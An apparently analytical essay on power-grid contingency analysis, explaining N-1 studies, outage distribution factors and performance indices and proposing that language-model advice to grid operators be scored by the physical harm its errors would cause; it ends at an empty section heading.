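# Weighting AI advisory errors by physical consequence using grid contingency analysis

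## How a grid is operated and where a language model gives advice

Electricity grid engineers use contingency analysis to calculate what would happen if a line, transformer or generator suddenly dropped out of service. The analysis sorts possible faults by their physical result. Many change almost nothing, others overload a neighbouring line, and a few could start a blackout. In the last few years, laboratories and vendors have begun building assistants for these engineers on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and those assistants make mistakes. People who test language models mostly judge only whether the text is right or wrong. Contingency analysis could be used to weight each mistake by the harm it would do to the grid if somebody acted on it.

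### Power takes every path at once

A transmission grid is a high-voltage network that carries power from generators to the areas where customers use it. Engineers model it as buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customer demand meet, and branches, the lines and transformers that join them. Generation has to match demand plus losses at every moment, or the system's frequency drifts from its set value (60 hertz in North America).

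Each branch has a rating, the most power it can carry without overheating. A line loaded above its rating heats up and sags, and if it sags into a tree it short-circuits. Protective relays, which are automatic switches, disconnect equipment that carries too much power. The power then moves to other branches, which may overload and disconnect too. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the way a single overload can grow into a cascading outage and a regional blackout.

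Nobody can send power down a chosen line. Take an invented grid of three buses, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines. A generator at A produces 90 megawatts (MW), and customers at C use 90 MW. The direct line from A to C carries 60 MW, and the other 30 MW flows through B, because that route is electrically twice as long and so carries half as much. If the direct line is rated at 50 MW, it is overloaded, and the operator must change where power enters the grid, unless they switch lines or cut off customers. Moving 30 MW of generation from A to a second plant at B reduces the flow on the direct line by only 10 MW, to its 50 MW rating, which is hard to guess from a diagram of the grid.

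The calculation behind these figures is a power flow. It takes the generation and demand at every bus, together with the connections and electrical properties of the branches, and computes how much power each branch carries. The simpler version has the misleading name of DC power flow, though it describes an alternating-current grid. It assumes that every voltage sits at its normal level and it ignores losses. The flow on a line between buses 1 and 2 is then

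f = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends (how far the alternating wave at one bus runs ahead of the wave at the other) and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Add the condition that the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it, and the result is a set of linear equations that a computer solves in one step.

AC power flow drops DC power flow's assumption about voltage. It also includes reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle and does no useful work but holds voltages up. Its equations are nonlinear, so the computer starts from a guess and improves it, and sometimes it never reaches a solution. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators treat a contingency that will not solve as a possible voltage collapse and usually call an engineer at once to find out whether the model is at fault. DC power flow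 cannot give this warning. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and lowers nearby voltages, while a lightly loaded one raises them, and voltages more than 10% above normal quickly damage insulation. An answer about overloads can therefore be correct under DC power flow and still miss a dangerous voltage problem.

### What operators do all day

North America has about 180 transmission operators, each running the equipment in its own territory, and 18 reliability coordinators, which monitor whole regions and can give the transmission operators binding instructions. Control-room staff at both see thousands of measurements, refreshed every few seconds. Software called a state estimator turns these into a consistent picture of the operating state, which is the current demand, generation, connections and flows.

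A second program uses that picture to run real-time contingency analysis. It removes one listed component from the model, solves a power flow, records any limit violations, and restores the component before testing the next. This is the N-1 test, though the list also includes some credible double losses, such as two lines on one tower. The list can exceed 9,000 cases for a large region. Standards adopted after the 2003 North American blackout require a reliability assessment at least every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails.

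Anderson and colleagues also describe how operators think, which is relevant to how they would use advice. Operators in the United States mostly come from line crews or from naval and nuclear plants, rather than from engineering degree programs. They tend to recognise a situation, think of one plausible action, imagine its result, and consider a second only if the first looks inadequate. In an example on Cascadia, a synthetic grid for training, an operator sees one of three parallel lines out of service and the other two each loaded to about 70% of their limit. The operator reasons that if either tripped, the remaining line would be loaded to 140% of its limit. The contingency program gives 134.8%, so the operator's estimate is slightly high but accurate enough to show that something has to be done.

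The operator's options can be ranked roughly by cost. Switching capacitors or reactors (devices that raise or lower voltage), changing a generator's voltage setting, and switching lines in or out of service are nearly free. Redispatch, which means raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others, costs money because it moves the system away from its cheapest schedule. Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, comes last. It is still an ordinary tool, and operators sometimes use it before anything further has failed. During a 2022 storm, they called for 500 MW of load shedding in advance to prevent a cascade. Operators have 15 minutes to correct a violation of the most dangerous class of limit, where a violation could lead to instability or cascading.

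Adjusting the taps on a transformer, which changes its voltage ratio, works very well against high voltage on the largest lines. Against low voltage, the same kind of adjustment typically makes the problem worse and may cause a collapse, and most US utilities forbid it in their manuals. An assistant could easily make the mistake of recommending it for low voltage too, and the advice would sound reasonable.

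Much of the work of operating a grid happens a day or months in advance. Owners need to take equipment out for maintenance, and every planned outage weakens the grid. Operators and coordinators study the next day with that equipment removed, and if a limit would be exceeded, they move the outage or change the generation plan. Study teams support them by running larger sets of simulations and turning the results into written procedures.

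### What language models are for

Much of the case for an assistant is that operators have a lot to read. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,926 pages in the North American reliability standards alone, before regional manuals and each utility's own procedures, and an operator may have to find the right passage while something is going wrong. Operators also have to read alarms, which Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts at 1,000 an hour. Most designs therefore have the language model answer questions, summarise alarms, run simulators or suggest actions, in some combination.

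eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), is meant to do nearly all of this. In the design, it reads procedures, suggests actions, tries them on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the grid) and recommends the best one to an operator, who decides. What Choi and colleagues tested was much smaller. A language model matched the names of equipment in the real-time model with the names of the same equipment in the planning model, and a simulation built on the matches closely followed the real-time case for one event. This is useful clerical work, but weak evidence about the quality of any advice. By December 2025 the same laboratory had gone on to an alarm tool, in which the assistant explains a burst of alarms and asks the operator to approve its next steps one at a time.

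In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) present a system they call an early prototype. Its language-model agents pass a user's typed request to conventional programs. One program finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits under AC power flow, and another runs N-1 studies. Every number in the reply must come from a stored program output, so the model has no reason to invent one.

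Even a trustworthy solver leaves plenty of room for error, because the assistant still has to choose which study to run, which results to pick out and how to interpret them, and its advice consists largely of those choices. Jin and colleagues asked six language models for the five most critical lines in a public 118-bus test system. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while the sixth replaced one line and reported 165%. In one of their printed examples, the program reports a successful solution with no broken limits, although generation falls about 374 MW short of the 4,242 MW demand. The agent noticed the gap and offered several guesses at the cause.

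Utilities have been slower than laboratories to adopt AI. In 2024, Anderson and colleagues identified few, if any, machine-learning tools for contingency analysis in control rooms. They attributed this to the constantly changing layout of the grid, which makes valid training data hard to produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes real-time recommendations to operators only as something decision-support systems "can" provide. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, found generative AI mainly in business functions such as customer chatbots, outage messages and drafting manuals.

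The best-known exception is in California, where the grid operator began piloting a generative AI tool in July 2025. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described the pilot as the first by a US grid operator. The tool reads free-form reports of equipment outages and connects them with other system data, so that staff spend less time sifting through information. The pilot followed listening sessions with more than 200 of the operator's staff. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, the tool is meant to improve the work process and does not make predictions. Energy Central's digest of that article reported that full rollout by the end of 2025 depended on review times falling meaningfully with no loss of reliability. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a 2026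 conference announcement that is as much advertising as evidence, presents the project as the arrival of "real AI" in grid operations.

Other sources from 2026 describe trials and funding more than routine use. In March, EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, demonstrated two assistants. One, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about alarms and has recently gained "basic suggested actions". EPRI keeps operational data separate from the language model and states that this design eliminates hallucinations. That claim seems too strong once the tool suggests actions, since a model can misread genuine data. The other, Raphson, drafts the scope of a study for an engineer to approve, then sets up and runs the simulations. EPRI lists Raphson's trials with protection software as current experiments. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the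 US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI for interconnection studies and real-time operator support. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found in October that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit were holding back wider use. None of these sources describes a control room where operators routinely take switching or redispatch advice from a language model.

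### Advisers and controllers

Grids have long had automatic controllers. Relays open circuits without human approval, and automatic generation control continuously adjusts the output of power plants. Utilities have begun to use machine learning for automatic control too. Stewart and colleagues cite a system at Entergy Louisiana that reroutes power automatically on the local distribution network and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. They add that the industry is still cautious about full autonomy and that high-consequence actions may need a manual fallback.

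The language-model assistants above are advisers. Their output goes to a person, or to a conventional program whose results a person reads. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. Ordinarily, an operator also tests a proposed action against the grid's present state and other contingencies, and gets the reliability coordinator's approval, before anyone issues a remote command or phones a crew to drive out and turn a crank.

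An advisory error is a wrong statement, a wrong recommendation or an omission in what a language model tells a person who decides what to do. It can affect the grid only through that person's decisions. The protection the person provides probably varies a great deal. In the alarm tool that Kroposki presents, the assistant asks whether to re-run a power flow, yes or no, and then asks in the same format whether to redispatch generation. A careless yes to the first question wastes a little computing time, while a careless yes to the second could change what power plants are doing.

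The Cascadia lines show why this makes answers hard to mark. The correct loading on the surviving line is 134.8%. If one assistant answers 174.8% and another answers 94.8%, both are wrong by forty percentage points, and a marker with an answer key would fail both. An operator who believes the first answer will relieve the lines, perhaps at more expense than necessary. An operator who believes the second will think the line stays within its limit and do nothing, so the loss of either line could start a cascade. To tell the two answers apart, a score has to measure something other than the size of the error.

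## Scoring a model's answers as text

To produce a text-based score, a person or program compares the model's answer with a reference, a rubric or a judge's opinion, without simulating what would happen to the grid if an operator followed the answer. Marking with an answer key, as in the Cascadia example, is one way to do this.

### What counts as one error

Text-based scores come in five common kinds. Each rests on an assumption about harm, which test designers rarely state.

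| Way of scoring | What counts as one error | What it assumes about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A question whose answer differs from the key | Every wrong answer does equal harm |
| Tolerance on numbers | A number outside a fixed band around the correct value | Harm starts at the edge of the band, wherever the equipment's limit lies |
| Rubric | Points lost on a list of qualities | Harm follows the rubric's weights |
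| Model judge | A low mark from another language model | Harm shows in the wording |
| Hallucination rate | A statement or answer without support | All fabrications do equal harm, and omissions do none |

EPRI's benchmark for the power sector is scored partly by exact match. Its questions, which began as multiple choice, were written and reviewed by 94 experts and cover 35 areas. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives scores of 88% for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the multiple-choice questions when the models could search the web. When they had to write short answers instead, GPT-5 fell to 67% and Grok 4 to 52%. Operators don't get a list of options, so the lower scores are probably a better measure of how well the models would advise them.

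EPRI also weights its questions 1, 2 or 3, according to whether an early-career engineer, an experienced engineer or a specialist should know the answer. These weights measure difficulty, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a wrong answer would be. Picking out the overloaded lines from a table of flows and ratings is easy, so a question about it would presumably get a weight of 1, even though an operator who isn't told about an overload can't relieve it.

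Even with an agreed answer key, graders have to decide how much of an answer counts as one error. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for searching the synthetic records of 761 pieces of grid equipment, asked them 300 questions, and marked each field of an answer separately. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74.2% when an answer counted only if every field was right. On the hardest questions, which compare several devices, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 got similar shares of fields right (35.1% and 30.4%) but very different shares of complete answers right (13.3% and 2.7%). Neither score depends on which field was wrong.

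A tolerance is less strict with numbers, but it doesn't account for where the limit is. Suppose a rule accepts any answer within 2% of the correct value. If a line's true loading is 101% of its rating, an answer of 99.5% passes, although it reports an overloaded line as within its rating. If the true loading is 40%, an answer of 44% fails, even though the error wouldn't change what any operator does.

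A hallucination is a fluent statement that neither the facts nor the supplied documents support, so hallucination rates don't count omissions. An assistant that correctly lists four of five dangerous contingencies and leaves out the fifth has a rate of zero. The rate also combines errors that need different defences. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates mistakes a model repeats however the user words the question from those that change with the wording, and points out that existing benchmarks count them alike. An operator who rephrases the question may notice if the answer changes, but a repeated mistake will look confirmed.

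### Letting another model do the marking

Marking written answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model to do it. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) has this model score answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, correctness, technical level, scientific level and explainability. A clear, detailed recommendation to disconnect the wrong line could score well on most of these. *ElecBench* (2024), an early test for power dispatch, has six broad criteria divided into 24 narrower ones. When *GAIA* (2024) used it to evaluate a new dispatch model, GPT-4 marked the answers and also scored slightly higher than that model.

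*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) notes that AI judges have known biases, including a preference for their own output. Its more basic objection is that an engineer can argue eloquently for a relay setting that disconnects the wrong equipment, and the mistake appears only when someone recomputes the setting against the case. The benchmark therefore scores the recomputed result and ignores the explanation.

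Medical studies give some idea of how far to trust a model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested cases in which the model should have expressed uncertainty. All four judge models' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the strictest clinician's. Such leniency matters most when people read a score as an absolute number, as a utility does when deciding whether an assistant is good enough for its control room. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, also found that a judge's harshness makes a difference when scores are read this way.

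### PS-HalluBench

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) does not use a model to judge answers. It has 200 questions written by hand, 40 in each of five categories. Numerical questions ask for a calculated quantity or an optimal decision, and topology questions ask which components are connected. Constraint questions ask which voltage, loading or generator limits a given grid violates, sometimes after a contingency. False-premise questions test whether the model notices a wrong assumption. Some of the assumptions are right, so a model can't score well by objecting to all of them. Abstention questions test whether the model recognises that it has too little information to answer.

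Ten language models answered all 200 questions without tools. Two authors then independently marked the 2,000 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They agreed on 97.85% of the answers and settled the other 43 by discussion. They required strict correctness and gave no partial credit. A constraint answer fails if it misses a violation, reports one that doesn't exist, or gives the wrong component or type of violation. Numerical operating values may be off by up to 2%, but a question about where to place generators requires exactly the right set of buses.

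| Category | Ten models together | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 31.00% | 60.0% |
| Topology | 30.00% | 70.0% |
| Constraints | 21.75% | 62.5% |
| False premise | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | 58.75% | 87.5% |
| All | 39.35% | 73.5% |

The overall 39.35% is a poor guide to what a good assistant can do, because at least half of the ten models are small, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the assistants now in development can call a solver. Still, GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, failed 15 of the 40 constraint questions, which are the closest to what an operator needs to know. The abstention result is also worrying, because the models handled 78% of the answerable questions correctly but only 41% of the unanswerable ones, often giving an answer that nothing supported. Such an answer is a false-safe error if it declares a dangerous state or contingency safe.

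When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified connection data for the topology questions, its score rose from 28 to 39 out of 40, and none of its correct answers became wrong. Most of its earlier mistakes came from relying on its memory of standard test networks.

The solver experiment used 40 new problems, each about where to place one to three small generators on a local network to reduce power losses and keep voltages near normal. GPT-5.4 alone found the best placement in 20% of cases. With ten solver runs, it reached 42.5% when it had to propose all ten placements at once, and 70% when it could propose two at a time and learn from the results. A simple rule of thumb combined with the solver reached 55% in a fraction of a second.

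The same experiment also measured how much worse each chosen placement was than the best one on the physical objective, and the method with fewer correct answers did much better. The rule of thumb was right in 55% of cases, but its placements were on average 21.76% worse than the best. Placements from a step-by-step search were on average only 3.29% worse, although it was right in only 35% of cases.

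PS-HalluBench's main score doesn't measure the physical consequences of errors. Of the 400 constraint answers, 313 failed, but the published totals don't separate missed overloads from invented ones, or a line at 101% of its rating from one at 150%. From the 21.75% score, an operator can learn that unaided models are unreliable at this task, but not how often a wrong answer would have left the grid in danger or which kinds of question need a second check.

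### Severity read from the wording

An obvious improvement is to grade errors by how bad they are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) does this for general knowledge, using the answers of 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download) to 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, finance and history. Two judge models, drawn from a pool that excluded the model under test, scored each answer's severity from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. If their scores differed by more than a point, a third judge also scored the answer. On this scale, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented statute presented with complete confidence scores 4.

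Wang then borrows a formula from earthquake science, where small tremors far outnumber large ones:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, and b is the slope. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. If b is smaller, severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

The paper mainly argues that error rate and severity profile are separate facts about a model. In principle, two models can have the same error rate and any two slopes, because the chance of making an error and the spread of severities among errors can vary independently. Among the 210 possible pairs of real models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and clearly different slopes when Wang used human-consensus scores, and 31 did on the judges' scores. Error rate accounted for only about 36% of the variation in slope.

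The leading example, which compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B, is weaker than its slopes suggest. Both models erred on 58.6% of questions, and their slopes of 0.655 and 1.122 suggest that DeepSeek's errors are much more often severe. But Wang's table of expected errors per million questions gives almost the same number at severity 3 or higher, 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral, and Ministral has more at 2.5 or higher. This is probably because Wang fits each slope only above a cutoff chosen separately for each model. In the full results, the cutoff is 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so their slopes describe different ranges of the severity scale. A direct comparison of error counts is better evidence. It found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of errors at severity 3 or higher.

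The cutoff also affects the paper's finding about model size. Larger models had smaller slopes, with a rank correlation of −0.56 on the judges' scores and −0.86 on human scores (−1 is a perfect inverse ordering). With the same low cutoff for every model, the correlation on the judges' scores becomes about +0.8. Wang interprets the finding to mean that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a larger share of their remaining serious errors is fabrication. Human raters found that fabrications made up 39% of high-severity errors and none of the mildest, partly because the scale reserves its top grades for fabrication.

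Three people also scored 519 of the answers. Ranking the models by slope gave nearly the same order with their scores as with the judges' (a correlation of 0.89), but the judges were too harsh on individual answers. In a separate audit, a third of the answers that the judges had marked 2 were correct or almost correct. Some were only wordy and hedged, and others gave a rounded figure, as engineers often do. Slopes fitted to easy questions failed to predict how many severe errors a model would make on hard ones. Only 4 of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5, and most were too low. This is discouraging for grid use, because the hard cases are the ones that matter and operators need to predict errors before those cases occur. Wang tested no proprietary models or specialised reasoning models.

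*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades severity by tone. The researchers showed models pictures with a key detail missing, such as a clock without hands, and asked them to read that detail. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply from 1 to 5 without seeing the picture. A refusal gets 1, a hedged or partial guess gets 3, a confident and specific invention gets 4, and an elaborate one gets 5. This is a reasonable measure of how strongly a model commits to an answer when any specific reading is a fabrication, but it could easily misrank danger on a grid. "Probably no overload" about an overloaded line would score lower than a precise, invented loading for a line with plenty of spare capacity.

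Scoring severity by wording works especially poorly for false-safe errors, because they sound calm. In a control room, the most dangerous advice may be "no action needed". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) searches medical answers for phrases that carry risk, and acknowledges that its patterns may miss subtle forms of unsafe guidance.

### The same sentence on three evenings

Suppose that two identical lines supply a town with all its power, and an assistant advises the operator that either line could carry the whole load alone. On a mild evening, each line is at 45% of its rating, so losing one would put the other at 90%, and the advice is correct. On a colder evening, each is at 52%, so losing one would put the other at 104%. The advice is wrong, but a small adjustment would fix the problem. On the coldest evening, each is at 70%, so losing one would put the other at 140%, and it might disconnect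 as well, leaving the town without power.

Exact-match marking can separate the answer on the mild evening from the other two, but it can't separate those two from each other. Wang's scale and Hong and colleagues' rubric would also give the two wrong answers the same grade, because the words, the confidence and the kind of mistake are identical. Text-based methods measure severity from the sentence alone, but for an operator it also depends on the grid and on when the answer is given.

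An error's consequences also depend on whether the reader acts on it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) observes that a hedged error that the user discounts can get the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. Hong and colleagues' rubric may still be useful here, because confidence and detail probably affect whether an operator follows the advice, even though they don't affect how much power the surviving line can carry.

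### Where text scores earn their place

Text scoring has practical advantages that would be hard to match with a physical score. It is easy to repeat. EPRI ran each model three times to report the uncertainty, and EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub* adds results as new models come out. Text scoring also requires no grid model, so a university or vendor can do it without a utility's confidential data.

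Scoring answers as text can also expose incompetence before any harm results. A model that mistakenly treats DC power flow as a check on voltages will give acceptable advice while voltages stay within limits. Simulating the effects of that advice on ordinary days would show no damage, but one direct question would reveal the error. Because dangerous operating states are rare, a score that counted only physical harm could need a great many cases to detect a weakness that a short written test would find.

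Publishing a test makes it easy to repeat but shortens its useful life, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 benchmarks for ways they could mislead someone making a real decision, and most did badly on how long they would stay useful. They add that a test can be good for research without being fit to support such decisions.

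EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact, and to keep engineers reviewing anything critical to safety or reliability. This is sensible, but to identify those uses a utility has to know what would happen on its own grid if an answer were wrong, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

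## N-1 security assessment and its measures of severity

Grid operators already calculate throughout the day how equipment failures would affect their own grid. They don't do this for bad advice, but the results list the limits that the grid would exceed and by how much, information that text-based scores lack.

### From operating state to ranked list

The calculation starts with the grid's operating state. The state estimator supplies flows and voltages, and the model also needs correct switch positions, generator outputs and line impedances (a line's total opposition to current, including its reactance). The program first solves a power flow for the grid as it stands, and analyzes contingencies only if this base case solves.

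Anderson and colleagues define a contingency as the loss of any line, transformer, generator or circuit breaker. They add that, in practice, utilities' contingency lists include only equipment above 99 kV and generators of at least 50 MW, along with credible double losses.

To remove a component, the program opens the circuit breakers in the model that would isolate it. *Transmission Contingency Modeling*, a set of slides from the US university research consortium PSERC, explains that losing a line normally leaves supply and demand in balance, and the same power spreads over the remaining lines. Losing a generator leaves the grid short of power, so other generators have to produce more, and the model needs a rule for which ones do. The model also has to include remedial action schemes, which are automatic responses that engineers have set up in advance for some contingencies.

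The program then solves the power flow and compares each branch's loading with its rating and each bus's voltage with its permitted range. Control-room software labels a contingency "harmful" if a loading exceeds 100% of the rating or a voltage leaves its range, and "potentially harmful" if a loading reaches 95%. It then ranks the contingencies to find the most severe one. Among generator losses, this is usually the loss of the largest unit.

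How quickly operators must respond depends on the kind of violation. For ordinary overloads and voltage problems, they decide whether to act before the contingency occurs. They must act within 15 to 30 minutes if the contingency would cut off customers, collapse the voltage or break one of the limits that guard against cascading. These rules already form a crude, two-level severity scale.

### What the rules require

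The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the rules in North America. Its *TOP-001-6* contains the 30-minute rule for assessments and requires each transmission operator to start its operating plan when an assessment finds that the grid exceeds a limit. If two sources give different limits, the operator must follow the stricter one. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, points out that a person makes the assessment. The contingency program and the state estimator only provide information for it. An assistant that summarises contingency results for an operator would therefore influence the part of the process that depends on human judgment.

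*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires grid operators to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes and use the results to classify the state of the grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay within them after any listed contingency, once operators had taken their available remedial actions. In the alert state, flows and voltages are still within limits, but at least one listed contingency would cause a violation that those actions couldn't remove. In the emergency state, a limit is already violated. Frequency problems and shortages of reserve power can also move a grid out of the normal state.

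European operators must consider probability when they draw up their contingency lists. They classify contingencies as ordinary, exceptional (several losses with a common cause) or out-of-range, and must add an exceptional contingency when weather makes it much more likely or when its impact would be high. Each contingency is then either included or excluded.

The regulation exempts operators from the N-1 criterion during switching sequences and while they prepare and carry out remedial actions, when they might well consult an assistant. Unless a member state decides otherwise, it also exempts them where the consequences would stay local, so a town could lose its supply after a single failure on a grid that complies with the rules.

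### Predicting flows without solving again

A fresh power flow for each contingency takes time, and engineers have a shortcut for the loss of a line. The line outage distribution factor, d, is the share of the lost line's flow that moves to a particular surviving line:

new flow = old flow + d × flow on the lost line

Both flows on the right are those before the loss. With three identical lines in parallel, each remaining line picks up half of what the lost line carried, so d is 0.5.

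To calculate d, engineers leave the line in the model and add an imaginary transfer of power between its two ends. They make the transfer just large enough that the line carries the transfer and nothing else, so that for the rest of the grid the line might as well be gone. Suppose that a fraction φₖ of any such transfer flows along the line itself and a fraction φ flows along the surviving line. If the line originally carried fₖ, the imaginary transfer has to be fₖ / (1 − φₖ), and therefore

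d = φ / (1 − φₖ)

For the three identical lines, both fractions are one third, and d = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5.

*Lecture 14* (Overbye, 2022) works through a five-bus grid in which the lost line carries 128 MW. φₖ is 0.7273 and φ is 0.0909, so the imaginary transfer is 469 MW and d is 0.333. The formula predicts that a neighbouring line will gain about 43 MW, which matches the full power flow, where that line's flow rises from 63 to 106 MW.

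The factors depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. They don't change with generation or demand, as *Use of Power Flow Controllers to Enhance Transmission Network Utilisation* (2019) notes in a study of the Irish grid, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them until somebody switches a line. Severity does change with generation and demand, because it also depends on the flow on the lost line and the spare capacity of the other lines.

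Rankings based on these factors can be very accurate for overloads. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* (2026) compared one such ranking with a ranking from full AC power flows and found a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). The factor-based ranking also identified all of the most critical outages. However, like DC power flow, the factors give no information about voltage.

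The formula fails if the lost line was the only connection between two parts of the grid. All of the imaginary transfer then flows along that line, so φₖ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Losing the line splits the grid in two, and each part has to balance its own generation and demand.

Double outages need a different formula because the effects of two single outages don't add. In another of Overbye's examples, the factors imply that one outage alone would add about 13 MW to a third line and that another alone would take about 8 MW off it. Adding these gives a rise of 5 MW, but with both lines out the flow rises by only 0.5 MW, from 117.5 to 118.0. The error can be much larger, and it can be in the dangerous direction, underestimating the flow. If the three identical lines carry 65 MW each and two of them fail, adding the single-outage effects gives 130 MW on the last line, when it would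 actually carry all 195 MW.

### Putting a number on severity

A grid fails the N-1 test whether a contingency would load a line to 101% or 150% of its rating, and passes whether the worst contingency would leave its most heavily loaded line below 60% or at 99.9%. The result doesn't indicate how bad a violation would be, how likely the contingency is, how much margin remains or how many customers might lose power.

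Engineers first quantified severity mainly to save computing time. Ejebe and Wollenberg (1979), in *Automatic Contingency Selection*, ranked line and generator outages by expected severity, based on falling voltages and overloaded circuits. A program could then run full tests from the top of the list and stop partway down. This is safe only if the ranking is good, because the program will not test a dangerous contingency ranked below the stopping point.

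The classic measure is the performance index. Salako, Osikomaiya and Olamiju (2026), in *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening*, give the version for line flows as

PI = Σ (w / 2n) × (P / Pmax)²ⁿ

The sum runs over all the lines. P is the flow on a line after the contingency, Pmax is the line's capacity, w is a weight and n sets how steeply the penalty rises. The exponent 2n is even, so the direction of the flow makes no difference. A similar index for voltage divides the deviation of each bus's voltage from its set value by the permitted deviation, and Salako and colleagues add the two indices together.

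The sum includes lines that are well below their limits, which can cause a problem called masking. Suppose one contingency would leave one line at 120% of its rating and nine others at 10%, while a second would leave ten lines at 80%. Only the first overloads a line. The table compares the two contingencies, leaving out the constant w / 2n because it is the same for both. The summed overloads assume each line is rated at 100 MW.

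| Measure | One line at 120%, nine at 10% | Ten lines at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Performance index, squares | 1.53 | 6.4 |
| Fourth powers | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Sixth powers | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Eighth powers | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Summed overloads | 20 MW | 0 MW |

With squares, the harmless contingency scores about four times as high as the dangerous one. Fourth powers still rank the two in the wrong order. Sixth powers rank them correctly, and eighth powers make the difference clear, because the worst line dominates the sum more as the power increases.

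Salako and colleagues give n = 1 as the default, which gives squared terms. They use the combined index to measure the security of simulated contingencies, and train classifiers to sort these into safe, moderate and severe. Their best classifier scored 0.97 on a 30-bus test grid, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. That is impressive agreement with the labels, but the classifier will also have learned any masking that affected them.

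A high exponent makes the index harder to estimate accurately without solving every case. Many ranking methods calculate how fast the index starts to change as a line's connection weakens, then extrapolate linearly to a complete outage. When the index curves steeply, this estimate is wrong and contingencies end up in the wrong order. Gossman (2010), in *A New Proposed Method of Contingency Ranking*, replaced the ratio of flow to rating with the difference between them, which makes the index more linear. The average error fell by almost 30% in the most linear version, though the test grid had only four buses. Mikolinnas and Wollenberg, in *An advanced contingency selection algorithm*, had earlier found a way to produce nearly the same ranking as a DC power flow for each case, in a fraction of the time. Their method addresses the estimation error but would not by itself correct masking in the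 index.

In *Analysis of Automatic Contingency Selection Algorithms*, Halpin, Fischl and Fink (1984) measured the quality of such rankings by their capture rate, the share of limit-breaking contingencies they catch, and by their false-alarm rate. They also showed how to choose the weights to raise the capture rate and lower the false-alarm rate. Distinguishing misses from false alarms is just as useful for advice, where a missed contingency is usually the more dangerous mistake.

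Summed overloads avoid masking, because a line contributes only what it carries above its rating. But the sum is zero when ten lines are at 99% of their ratings, a state most operators would want to know about. One remedy is to start counting at a loading below the rating. The index in *Online Static Security Assessment of Power Systems Based on Lasso Algorithm* (2018) has separate alarm and security limits, and sorts contingencies into three classes.

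Totals also hide how an overload is distributed. Five lines at 108% are worse than one at 130% by the number of violations and by their sum (40 percentage points above the limit against 30). The single line is much worse by the largest violation, and it would probably also trip sooner. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) calculates the number, the sum and the maximum separately and combines them with weights. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two contingencies.

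In the prototype assistant GridMind, the language model makes this choice as it writes. Jin and colleagues describe an outage on the public 118-bus test grid that loads two lines to 118% and 121% and lowers the voltage at one bus to 92.8% of normal. The model ranks the outage as critical because it combines overloads with low voltage, without using a fixed formula. This approach is flexible and easy to read, but it makes the ranking harder to repeat and may be one reason six models given the same tools didn't all name the same five lines.

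### Probability times severity

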